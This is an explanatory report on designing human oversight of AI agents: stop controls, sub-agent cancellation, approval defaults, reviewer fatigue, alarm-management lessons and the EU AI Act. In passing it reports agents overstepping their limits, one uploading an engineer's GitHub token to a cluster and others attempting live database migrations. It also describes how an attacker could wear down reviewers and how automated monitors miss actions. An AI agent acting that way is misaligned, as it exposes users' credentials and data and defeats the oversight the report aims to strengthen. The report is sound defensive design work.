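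### What a stop control has to do

The damage an agent does before it stops depends on more than how fast the halt works:

damage = rate of harmful actions × (time to notice + time to reach the control + time for the halt to take effect)

Suppose an agent deletes five emails a second. Its user takes 60 seconds to notice, 120 to reach the computer and 5 to kill the process, so the agent deletes 925 emails. Making the halt instantaneous would save only 25. A stop button on the user's phone that took 10 seconds to reach would save 550. Limiting the agent to one deletion every two seconds would reduce the total to about 93, even if the user reacted no faster.

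A remote control also has to show whether it worked. In February 2026 Willison tried a new Claude Code feature for sending instructions to a computer from a phone or browser. After he restarted the program on the computer, existing sessions returned unexplained errors instead of a message that they had ended. He expected Anthropic to fix such problems quickly, but in an emergency, those errors wouldn't have shown an operator whether the agent was still running.

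Stopping an agent must also stop the work it has handed to others. Many agents start sub-agents to do parts of the task, and OpenClaw runs up to eight at a time by default. According to OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping*, sending "/stop" in the conversation ends the current work, clears the queue and cancels active sub-agents. However, one of the abort functions available to other programs leaves sub-agents running unless the program specifies which run to stop. Sub-agents also continue if the agent that started them times out. To stop a script running in the background, OpenClaw users are told to ask the agent to kill it, so the stop again depends on the model.

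Even killing the software may not end the work for good. When OpenClaw restarts, it automatically resumes sub-agents that were recently interrupted, including by a hard kill. This is convenient after a power cut, but a user who killed the program to stop its agents could restart it and find that some of the work had resumed. Claude Code has a milder version of this problem. Stopping an unattended run with the standard termination signal ends the running command and prevents new ones from starting. But Anthropic notes that if the user later resumes the session, the agent continues the unfinished turn unless the user sent an interrupt before stopping the program.

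Designers have a good reason to make work resumable, because people hesitate to press a button that could lose them an hour's progress. If pausing loses almost no work, they can do it on a vague suspicion. At Waterfall, some train guards were reluctant to challenge a driver, and users may be similarly reluctant to interrupt an agent that is probably right. The solution is to offer both a "pause" control, which keeps the work so that the user can continue it, and a "cancel" control, which ends the work until a person gives a new instruction.

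Stopping an agent doesn't cancel its access to other services. In one incident Anthropic recorded, an agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster. Killing that agent would have left a working token on the cluster. The engineer could revoke the token at GitHub, even if nobody could reach the agent's computer. Credentials are easier to revoke quickly if each agent has its own, because revoking shared ones also locks out people and other programs.

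After a stop, the user needs to know what the agent finished, what it left half done and what is still running. OpenClaw treats an incomplete cancellation as an error and reports how many sub-agents it stopped and how many it failed to stop, which is more useful than a message saying only "stopped". Its documentation also warns that acknowledging a request doesn't mean the cleanup has finished.

Finally, users should practice stopping their agents. Yue spent weeks testing her agent on a small inbox, where it followed her instruction, but that didn't show whether she could stop it. In a useful rehearsal, the user would give the agent a harmless job with a long loop, a sub-agent and a background script. The user would then stop it from a phone, time how long each part took to end, and restart the software to see whether anything resumed. Testing the button on an idle agent would be too easy.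 The daily checks of the Tangara's pedal had a similar gap, because they never tested it with an unconscious driver.

### Halting a half-finished database migration

A stopped train is usually safe, but a half-finished database migration (a change to how a database stores its information) may be more dangerous than one that was completed or never started. Anthropic's incident log includes a case in which an agent attempted migrations on a live database.

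Suppose an online shop stores a million prices in dollars, and an agent is converting them to cents by multiplying each by 100. It converts 10,000 at a time, and somebody stops it after 60 batches. The price column now contains 600,000 prices in cents and 400,000 in dollars. If the shop's software reads them all as dollars, a $20 shirt whose price was converted costs $2,000, and if it reads them all as cents, one whose price wasn't converted costs 20 cents.

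Restarting the agent could make this worse, because if it began again from the first price, it would multiply 600,000 prices by 100 a second time. If the stop came in the middle of batch 61, someone also has to find out whether the database saved that batch. Killing the agent doesn't necessarily cancel a command it has already sent, because the database runs on its own server and may finish running it.

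It would be safer to complete or undo the current batch, start no more, keep the shop closed and report which prices had changed. But if the agent is working on the wrong database, even finishing the current batch does harm. The user therefore needs a choice between stopping at the next safe point and stopping immediately. Stopping at the next safe point should have a deadline, perhaps ten seconds, so that the agent can't use it to keep working.

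A better plan would make every stopping point safe. The agent could write the new prices in a separate column and leave the old ones alone. Once someone had checked the results, the shop could switch to the new column, and the agent could delete the old one weeks later. Stopping during the conversion would then leave the shop running on its old prices. Alternatively, the database could treat the whole conversion as one transaction, so an interruption would undo all of it. That is simpler, but it may prevent staff from changing prices until the conversion finishes.

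### How often experienced users interrupt

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines when people stop Anthropic's agents. The study covered millions of interactions with Claude Code and with Anthropic's interface for developers, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*. New users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often. According to Blockchain News, new users interrupted about 5 percent of turns and experienced users 9 percent, where a turn is the work an agent does before handing control back to the user.

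Anthropic's summary, reposted in CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, describes experienced users as letting the agent run and "intervening only when needed". This is a reasonable interpretation of the figures, but they measure only how often people intervened, not how often intervention was needed.

Some of the increase may come from the change in settings. A user who approves each action can object by refusing a prompt, while a user who approves everything automatically has to interrupt the agent. If the interruption rate depended only on the setting, and sessions had equally many turns under both, a rise from 5 to 9 percent would require people to interrupt 1 percent of turns with manual approval and 21 percent with automatic approval. That difference seems too large for the setting to be the whole explanation. Experienced users may also give the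 agent harder tasks, or recognize sooner when it is going wrong.

The comparison may not follow the same people over time, either. Users who found the agent frustrating may have given up long before their 750th session. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), another repost, includes Anthropic's own caution about the approval figures. Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time, so part of the rise may reflect people changing the settings to give the agent more independence as they learned what it could do.

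An interruption shows that somebody was paying attention at that moment, but the study can't show what was happening in the other 91 percent of turns. Many of those turns probably contained nothing to stop. According to jc-aiwiki, a summary of the study, the median turn lasted 45 seconds and the longest 0.1 percent lasted more than 45 minutes. People who watch the longest turns are in much the same position as Mackworth's observers, who missed more signals after half an hour. Researchers could measure their attention by having an agent do something visibly wrong at a random time in a harmless environment and recording how long users take to stop it.

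### What happens when nobody answers

An agent that needs approval from an absent user can wait, refuse the action, go ahead or end the task. The documentation of three products shows that the answer can vary even within one product:

| Situation | If nobody answers |
|---|---|
| Claude Code in a terminal: deleting a critical folder, in auto mode or with permission checks bypassed | Refuses after two minutes and continues other work |
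| The same deletion, if the user has written a rule requiring a prompt | Waits without a time limit |
| Claude Code running unattended, with nothing set up to answer prompts | Refuses and continues |
| Claude Code running unattended, with another program set up to answer | Waits for that program, unless the user has turned prompts off |
| OpenClaw: approval request | Refuses after a time limit |
| OpenClaw: no approval interface available | Refuses or goes ahead, depending on a setting |
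| Cloudflare's tools for building agents | Waits for a period the developer chooses, then does what the developer has specified |

Claude Code's two-minute limit applies to prompts about deleting folders such as the user's home directory. If three of these prompts go unanswered, the program immediately refuses any further such deletions until the user sends a new message. This keeps prompts from piling up while the user is away. Claude Code is also less likely to end a task than it was. Anthropic wrote in March that unattended runs would end if its automated reviewer blocked too many actions, but according to the current documentation, the agent continues without the blocked action.

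The OpenClaw rules are easier to get wrong. In OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, a request that times out counts as a refusal. A separate fallback setting applies when no approval interface is available. One example configuration sets it to "deny", but a documented default for the host computer turns approval prompts off and sets the fallback to "full", which allows the command. A user who later turned prompts on without changing the fallback might wrongly assume that commands will be denied when no approver can be reached.

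Cloudflare's *Human in the loop* lets the developer decide what happens when nobody answers. Its example allows seven days for a response, after which it suggests passing the request to someone else or rejecting it automatically. That may suit an expense claim, but a server change approved after six days may no longer make sense. Lecture slides from UT Austin suggest making each approval valid for one exact action and having it expire, after 15 minutes in their example. If the action changes in the meantime, the software rejects the approval.

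### Which default suits which action

A missing answer isn't evidence that the user agrees, so the default should depend on what a mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that the user would have refused the action, *L* the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, and *D* the cost of delaying a wanted one until the user returns. On average, going ahead is better than refusing if:

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *D*

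Here are four made-up cases, with costs in hours of work:

| Action | *p* | *L* | *D* | Expected cost of going ahead | Expected cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming files | 10% | 0.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9 |
| Permanently deleting an old backup | 1% | 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| Installing an urgent security fix | 5% | 20 | 40 | 1 | 38 |
| Wiping a server that may have been hacked | 5% | 1,000 | 40 | 50 | 38 |

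The agent should rename the files and tell the user how to undo the change. It shouldn't delete the backup, even though the user would almost certainly have agreed, because waiting would do little harm. Notice of a reversible action has to reach the user while they can still undo it. Emails in the trash, for example, can be recovered only until the provider empties the trash.

Time-critical actions are harder because refusing can also do harm, as it did when blocked prescriptions delayed patients' treatment. Installing the security fix is the better choice according to the figures, but the owner should authorize such nighttime fixes in advance. Otherwise, an agent that misjudged the urgency could give itself permission. For the hacked server, the estimates for acting and waiting are so close that a small error in any of them would change which is better. The agent should contact a second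 person and meanwhile do something reversible, such as disconnecting the server from the network.

When nobody answers a prompt, treating it as refused is usually better than waiting if the agent has other useful work. The user then returns to a short list of refused actions instead of a queue of prompts they are tempted to clear all at once. Waiting makes more sense when the rest of the work depends on the answer. If a refusal interrupts a half-finished migration, the agent has to reach a safe point before leaving it.

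### Why only a person should reset an idle timer

Some timeouts check whether a person is still present. For example, an agent might pause if its user has done nothing for ten minutes. If the agent's own commands reset that timer and it issues one every 20 seconds, the timer will never run out, even if the user has left. The horn sequencer at Hoxie disabled the train's alerter this way. Scheduled jobs, automatic replies and messages from other agents shouldn't reset the timer either, even if they arrive through the same chat window as the user's messages.

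Claude Code's deletion prompt follows this principle. Pressing any key stops the two-minute countdown, and the prompt then waits for an answer. A user who presses a key while typing something else does no harm, because the deletion still needs approval. It would be much more dangerous if the keypress counted as approval.

A timer that detects stuck software is different, and machine activity can reasonably reset it. An unattended Claude Code run waits for its background sub-agents after the main work has finished, but stops them after ten minutes of continuous idle waiting. That limit can detect stalled software but not an absent supervisor, so a designer who wants to guard against both needs two timers.

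Even a timer that only people can reset has limits. German train drivers, for example, learned to operate their reset pedals while drowsy. A click on "I'm still here" shows only that the user is present, and they may not know what the agent has been doing.

### Article 14 and Microsoft's draft code

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act will require a stop control for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". An agent stopped after converting only half of a shop's prices to cents would not have halted in a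 safe state.

Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on what a system produces. This is a modest requirement, and awareness may not be enough. Airport screeners became less inclined to report threats when threats were rare, even though the researcher had told them how rare they would be. The article doesn't require providers to show that overseers catch errors. It also sets no maximum time for a halt and doesn't mention sub-agents, so a stop button could appear to comply and still leave some of the work running.

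These rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, Article 14 will not apply to most assistants that tidy an inbox or write code, because its coverage depends on what a system is used for, not on how independently it acts.

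In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which proposes rules for how its own models behave (THE Journal, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, 2026). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept being shut down, and they must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and it intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

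This kind of training could make an agent less likely to look for a workaround after a refusal or an unanswered prompt, but it would be less useful for stopping a command that is already running. Even a model that fully accepts shutdown can't act on a message it hasn't received, and a loop that is deleting emails will continue until it finishes or something outside the model stops it.

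## Deciding how many approvals to ask for, and which

A stop button can only limit the damage after an agent has gone wrong, so most designers will also want a person to approve some actions in advance. Every request uses some of that person's limited attention. Refineries and chemical plants have faced a similar problem since at least the 1990s, when several accidents happened in plants whose operators had far more alarms than they could handle.

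### Alarm limits in industrial plants

On 24 July 1994, an explosion and fires hit the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Staff had faced a barrage of alarms for five hours beforehand, according to *Why is alarm management an issue?* from the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's information sheet *Better alarm handling* (2000) reports that two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds.

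Besides the alarms, HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* lists as causes a shut valve that the control system showed as open, a plant modification that nobody had properly assessed, and displays that gave no overview of the process. Staff also tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down. The alarms may have contributed to that mistake, because it is hard to reconsider a decision with a new alarm every few seconds.

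In 1999 EEMUA, an association of companies that use industrial equipment, published EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems. It recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation, and fewer than ten in the first ten minutes after a major upset. The American standard ISA-18.2 is similar. According to Emerson, which makes control systems, it treats one alarm every ten minutes as very likely to be acceptable and two as the most an operator can manage.

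Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA limits with figures from real plants:

| | EEMUA limit | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share marked high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

These figures came from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm-management software, and the note doesn't give the number of plants or how Matrikon chose them. The figures also aren't entirely consistent, since an average of 2,000 alarms a day is about 14 every ten minutes, but the same table gives 8 for power plants. Even so, the daily averages are 8 to 14 times the limit, which is too large a gap for careless counting to explain.

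There is less evidence on whether plants have improved since. The Energy Institute's *Guidance for optimising operator plant situational awareness by rationalising control room alarms* (2016) notes that meeting the limits may mean cutting alarms by a factor of ten, and that companies struggle to do this while keeping operators aware of what is happening. *Alarm Management – A Practical Guide* (2021), from the engineering company ABB, describes most of the systems its consultants see as "Reactive at best and often Overloaded". Plants with good alarm systems have less reason to call a consultant, so this probably overstates the problem.

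Operators can start ignoring alarms at much lower rates than those in the table. At a gas plant in Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998, operators routinely ignored alarms that came 300 to 400 times a day. In a control room example from Emerson, operators acknowledged all eight new alarms over 20 minutes but acted on only two.

Removing alarms can take a lot of work for a modest result. The Energy Institute describes a petrochemical plant where nine alarms caused 85 percent of the activity, and one of them sounded 921 times in a week. The company removed a quarter of its alarms and changed another 15 percent, but the average rate fell only from about ten alarms every ten minutes to seven. ABB reports a much larger fall at an Egyptian gas plant, from 400 alarms every ten minutes to 8, while shutdowns fell from 25 a year to 6. ABB was reporting on its own work, however,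 and without a comparison plant, other improvements might explain some of the drop in shutdowns.

The plants' practice of setting a limit and counting alarms against it is a more useful model for overseeing AI agents than the limit itself. Copying their figure of one alarm every ten minutes, or 48 in an eight-hour shift, would be a mistake, because an alarm can require several minutes of diagnosis and repair, while a person can judge a simple request in seconds. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends that organizations set a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer and level of risk. If requests exceeded it, the system would have to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. The paper doesn't suggest a number, and nobody seems to have measured one.

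### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, used a simulation to explore what such a limit might look like. Software called a guard gives each of an agent's actions a risk score, and passes those above a threshold to a person. The person is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then gets worse. After *n* reviews, the chance that they catch a dangerous action is:

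*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

Suppose that *C* is 25. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, and then reliability falls by two percentage points with each further review. At the 50th review, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5. It reaches 0.2 at the 65th and stays there, so from then on the reviewer approves four out of five dangerous actions.

Turan ran this on 125 actions by a coding agent. A high threshold sends the reviewer few actions, so the guard lets some dangerous ones through unseen. A low threshold sends many, and the reviewer gets tired and approves dangerous ones. The best result lay in between:

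| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to send to the reviewer | Dangers let through at that share | Dangers let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers, and says that the result follows from it. The simulated reviewer also never recovers, although people in the security-warning experiments regained about half of their lost attention overnight. And Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, of which 83 out of 125 needed approval or blocking. In ordinary use nearly all actions are safe, so a decent guard could let many more of them through without asking, with little added risk.

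A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on the curve. Suppose that an agent takes 125 actions, that the 40 most suspicious contain 45 percent of the dangers, and that the 80 most suspicious contain 90 percent. The dangers are spread evenly through whatever the reviewer sees. The share of dangers that get through is then:

| Reviewer | Sees 40 actions | Sees 80 | Sees all 125 |
|---|---|---|---|
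| Turan's curve, with a capacity of 25 | 58% | **42%** | 52% |
| The same curve, with every chance of a catch cut by a tenth | 62% | **48%** | 56% |
| Fatigue at a quarter of the speed | 56% | **19%** | 20% |
| Fatigue at an eighth of the speed | 55% | 14% | **10%** |
| Catches 17% of dangers in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that | 92% | **89%** | 90% |

The second row allows for mistakes by a fresh reviewer. HSE's *Control systems* typically assumes that an operator will fail to take the correct action one time in ten, even in a well-designed system, so that is a reasonable figure to use here. More dangers get through, but the best number of reviews stays the same, because the chance of catching a danger falls by the same proportion however many reviews there are. Slower fatigue does change the best number. If the reviewer tires a quarter as fast, 80 reviews are barely better than 125,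 and if they tire an eighth as fast, they should see everything. The argument for asking for fewer approvals therefore depends on how fast people tire, which researchers would need to measure.

The last row uses rates from Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. For a reviewer with these rates, changing the number of requests makes almost no difference. The designer would have to improve the requests or stop relying on them.

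Staffing can matter more than the threshold. On Turan's curve, 42 percent of the dangers get through when one person reviews 80 actions. When two people review 40 each, about 15 percent get through, and the guard never sent about two-thirds of those for review. A long break might help similarly if it restored the reviewer's attention.

Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones to wear the reviewer down. Sending fewer actions for review slowed the attack but didn't prevent it. When the guard sent 88 percent of routine actions for review, the attacker had a 40 percent chance of success after 50 harmless actions. When it sent 26 percent, the attacker needed about 100 harmless actions to have any chance, but by about 250 the attack worked as well as it ever did against the first guard.

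### Sorting an agent's actions

To ask less often without asking at random, a designer can sort actions by three properties. Reversibility is whether someone can fully undo the action, and for how long. Reach is how many people or systems it affects. Uncertainty covers both whether the software understands what the action will do and whether the user wants it. An agent that helps to run an online shop might have rules like these:

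| Action | Main consideration | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the customer database | Irreversible, affects every customer, never part of the job | Prevent |
| Redrafting a product description | Easy to undo, nobody else sees the draft | Run, with undo |
| Changing 60 prices | Reversible until somebody buys something | Batch |
| Replying to 15 routine emails | Irreversible, but each affects one person and can wait | Batch |
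| Sending a $900 refund | Hard to recover | Ask |
| Running a script that the software can't interpret | Unknown effects | Ask, or run on a copy |

The designer should start by withholding permissions the agent doesn't need, such as permission to delete the database, because this is more reliable than any approval request. HSE considers that an operator might fail as rarely as one time in a hundred, but only where the company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If even that would be too often for a particular disaster, the designer shouldn't rely on approval to prevent it.

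The next group is actions the agent can take without asking, and it should be by far the largest. The user needs a short record of what the agent did and how long they have to reverse it. Under HSE's principles for alarms, every alarm should be useful to the operator and have a defined response, so this group also includes actions whose approval requests would fail that standard. The agent shouldn't ask for approval if nobody can describe a case in which the user ought to refuse.

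Batching lets the user judge related actions together. A list of 60 old and new prices is easier to check than 60 separate requests, and it can reveal a pattern, such as every price having risen tenfold. But people tend to miss rare errors, such as one wrong price in a long list, so the software should put unusual changes at the top, for example any price that changes by more than half.

The remaining requests should describe the effects of the action. "Run refund.py with order 5512" tells the user little. A better request would state that the agent is about to send $900 to a bank account the shop has never paid before, that the bank can't reverse the payment, and that the customer originally paid $90. Most users would then spot the extra zero. The request also needs a sensible default in case nobody answers.

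If the agent takes 200 actions in a day, the rules might block 5, allow 165 that can be undone, group 26 into two batches for approval, and require individual approval for 4. The user then makes six decisions instead of 200. These numbers are invented, but a company can work out its own from a week of logs before it changes anything.

People will disagree about where some actions belong. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles, and it rated 45 of them safe as the cautious reviewer and 87 as the pragmatic one. Real colleagues may well differ too, so a company should settle the rules in advance rather than leave them to each reviewer. It also has to stop the top category from growing. Hills compared one company's alarms with the industry standards and found that the share marked high priority averaged five to six times the limit. Each team probably considers its own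 alarms important, and the same could happen with approval requests.

Sorting actions one at a time also misses dangers that arise from combining them. In Hossain and colleagues' invoice example, the agent built an ordinary-looking report from raw invoice data. The software needs to track where a file's data came from and request approval before the agent sends the file out.

### Friction, rotation, separate reviewers and practice

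Even with good rules, a person still has to judge some requests well. Mitchell and colleagues propose many ways to help with this, grouped by type of measure, but they haven't tested them with agents.

One group of proposals adds friction, meaning deliberate effort before a decision. The simplest form is the ordinary approval prompt, which makes the agent wait for explicit approval, but Anthropic's testers showed how little this can achieve. The security-dialog experiments give stronger support for making people handle the important detail, for example by typing it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest questions such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" These might work a few times a day, but if they came more often, users would probably paste in the same answer each time, much as doctors enter "Will monitor" when they override an alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge early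 evidence that people dislike systems that reduce overreliance, so users may also switch the friction off.

Rotation and breaks have been studied for longer than anything else on the list, but the studies were of people watching clocks and X-ray images. Breaks restored the attention of Mackworth's observers. With agents, rotation has an extra drawback, because a new reviewer doesn't know what the agent has been doing or why. Someone who takes over halfway through a complicated task may be more alert than their colleague and still make worse decisions. Rotation therefore suits streams of self-contained requests, such as refunds, better than one long programming job.

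Mitchell and colleagues also want to separate the reviewer from anyone who benefits when the agent's output is approved. This makes sense where the user is in a hurry or has a target to meet. But they cite no direct test of it with agents, and an independent reviewer may still not pay attention. Anthropic's testers had no stake in the code and still approved most of the dangerous commands. A separate reviewer also knows less about what the user wanted. For a large payment, it seems best to have the user confirm the purpose and a second person check the details.

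The last proposal is for people to regularly do the underlying work without AI. In experiments, returning control to operators from time to time has reduced complacency, but these experiments don't show whether an hour of practice a week would preserve a programmer's skills for years. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest reserving some decisions entirely for people. That is easier to keep up than a training exercise, because the work has to be done anyway.

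A company could look for signs of trouble in its records. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether people spend less time on each review while approving just as much, and whether they stop requesting more information as the stakes rise. They describe the second measure as a new proposal. The first is ambiguous, since reviewers also get faster as they learn. They also warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to it. A reviewer who knows the company flags quick approvals can wait ten seconds before clicking. Planted tests are harder to get around this way.

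### When most actions skip the person

A person can't refuse an action they never see, but whether fewer requests mean less oversight overall depends on what the person would have done with the extra ones. The evidence on that is mixed. When intensive care units limited their drug alerts to high-risk combinations, patients received fewer of those combinations. But in Yan's simulated day, people who saw only 10 requests refused no more of the unwanted actions than people who saw all 18. Removing safe requests can let people pay closer attention to the rest, at least in a long session, but doesn't guarantee that they will.

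The 2026 Singapore Consensus, an international statement of AI safety research priorities, favors asking people for fewer approvals. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from leading AI companies. Its companion report on agents concludes that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long and complex tasks. The report recommends asking people to decide at defined points, chosen by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and help from AI. It says that Anthropic and Perplexity both told the US government that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability, and that Microsoft argued for sending only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people. It also cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out.

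The report is good evidence that experts and companies agree about the problem. It is weaker evidence about the solution, because the companies it cites sell agents that are more convenient with fewer interruptions, and it gives no figure for how many requests a person can handle. It also recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, which is sensible if the company has checked the agent's work independently, but not if the only evidence is a long run of careless approvals.

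Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse version of this problem. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the training may reward whatever tired people approve, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. The agents would then become harder to oversee, even though no developer intended it.

Asking for fewer approvals makes the filter the point of failure. In the simplified model, when a person sees 80 actions, the filter has held back 10 percent of the dangerous ones, which even an alert person then can't catch. Real filters miss dangers too. In Anthropic's own test, its automated reviewer missed 17 percent of real oversteps. A filter's mistakes can also be more predictable than a person's, so an attacker who finds one kind of action that the filter always allows can use it repeatedly.

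For this reason, preventing the worst outcomes shouldn't depend on the filter at all. Withheld permissions and daily spending limits still work when the filter wrongly allows an action. The company should also have people check a random sample of the actions the filter allowed. Suppose it allows 900 actions a day, one of which is dangerous, and somebody checks 20. The chance of finding that day's dangerous action is about 2 percent, so sampling is a poor way to prevent any particular accident. But if the filter makes the same kind of mistake every day, the checks have about an 89 percent chance of revealing it within 100 days, provided the checker recognizes it. Sampling more heavily from new kinds of action, and from those the filter nearly blocked, would probably reveal it sooner.
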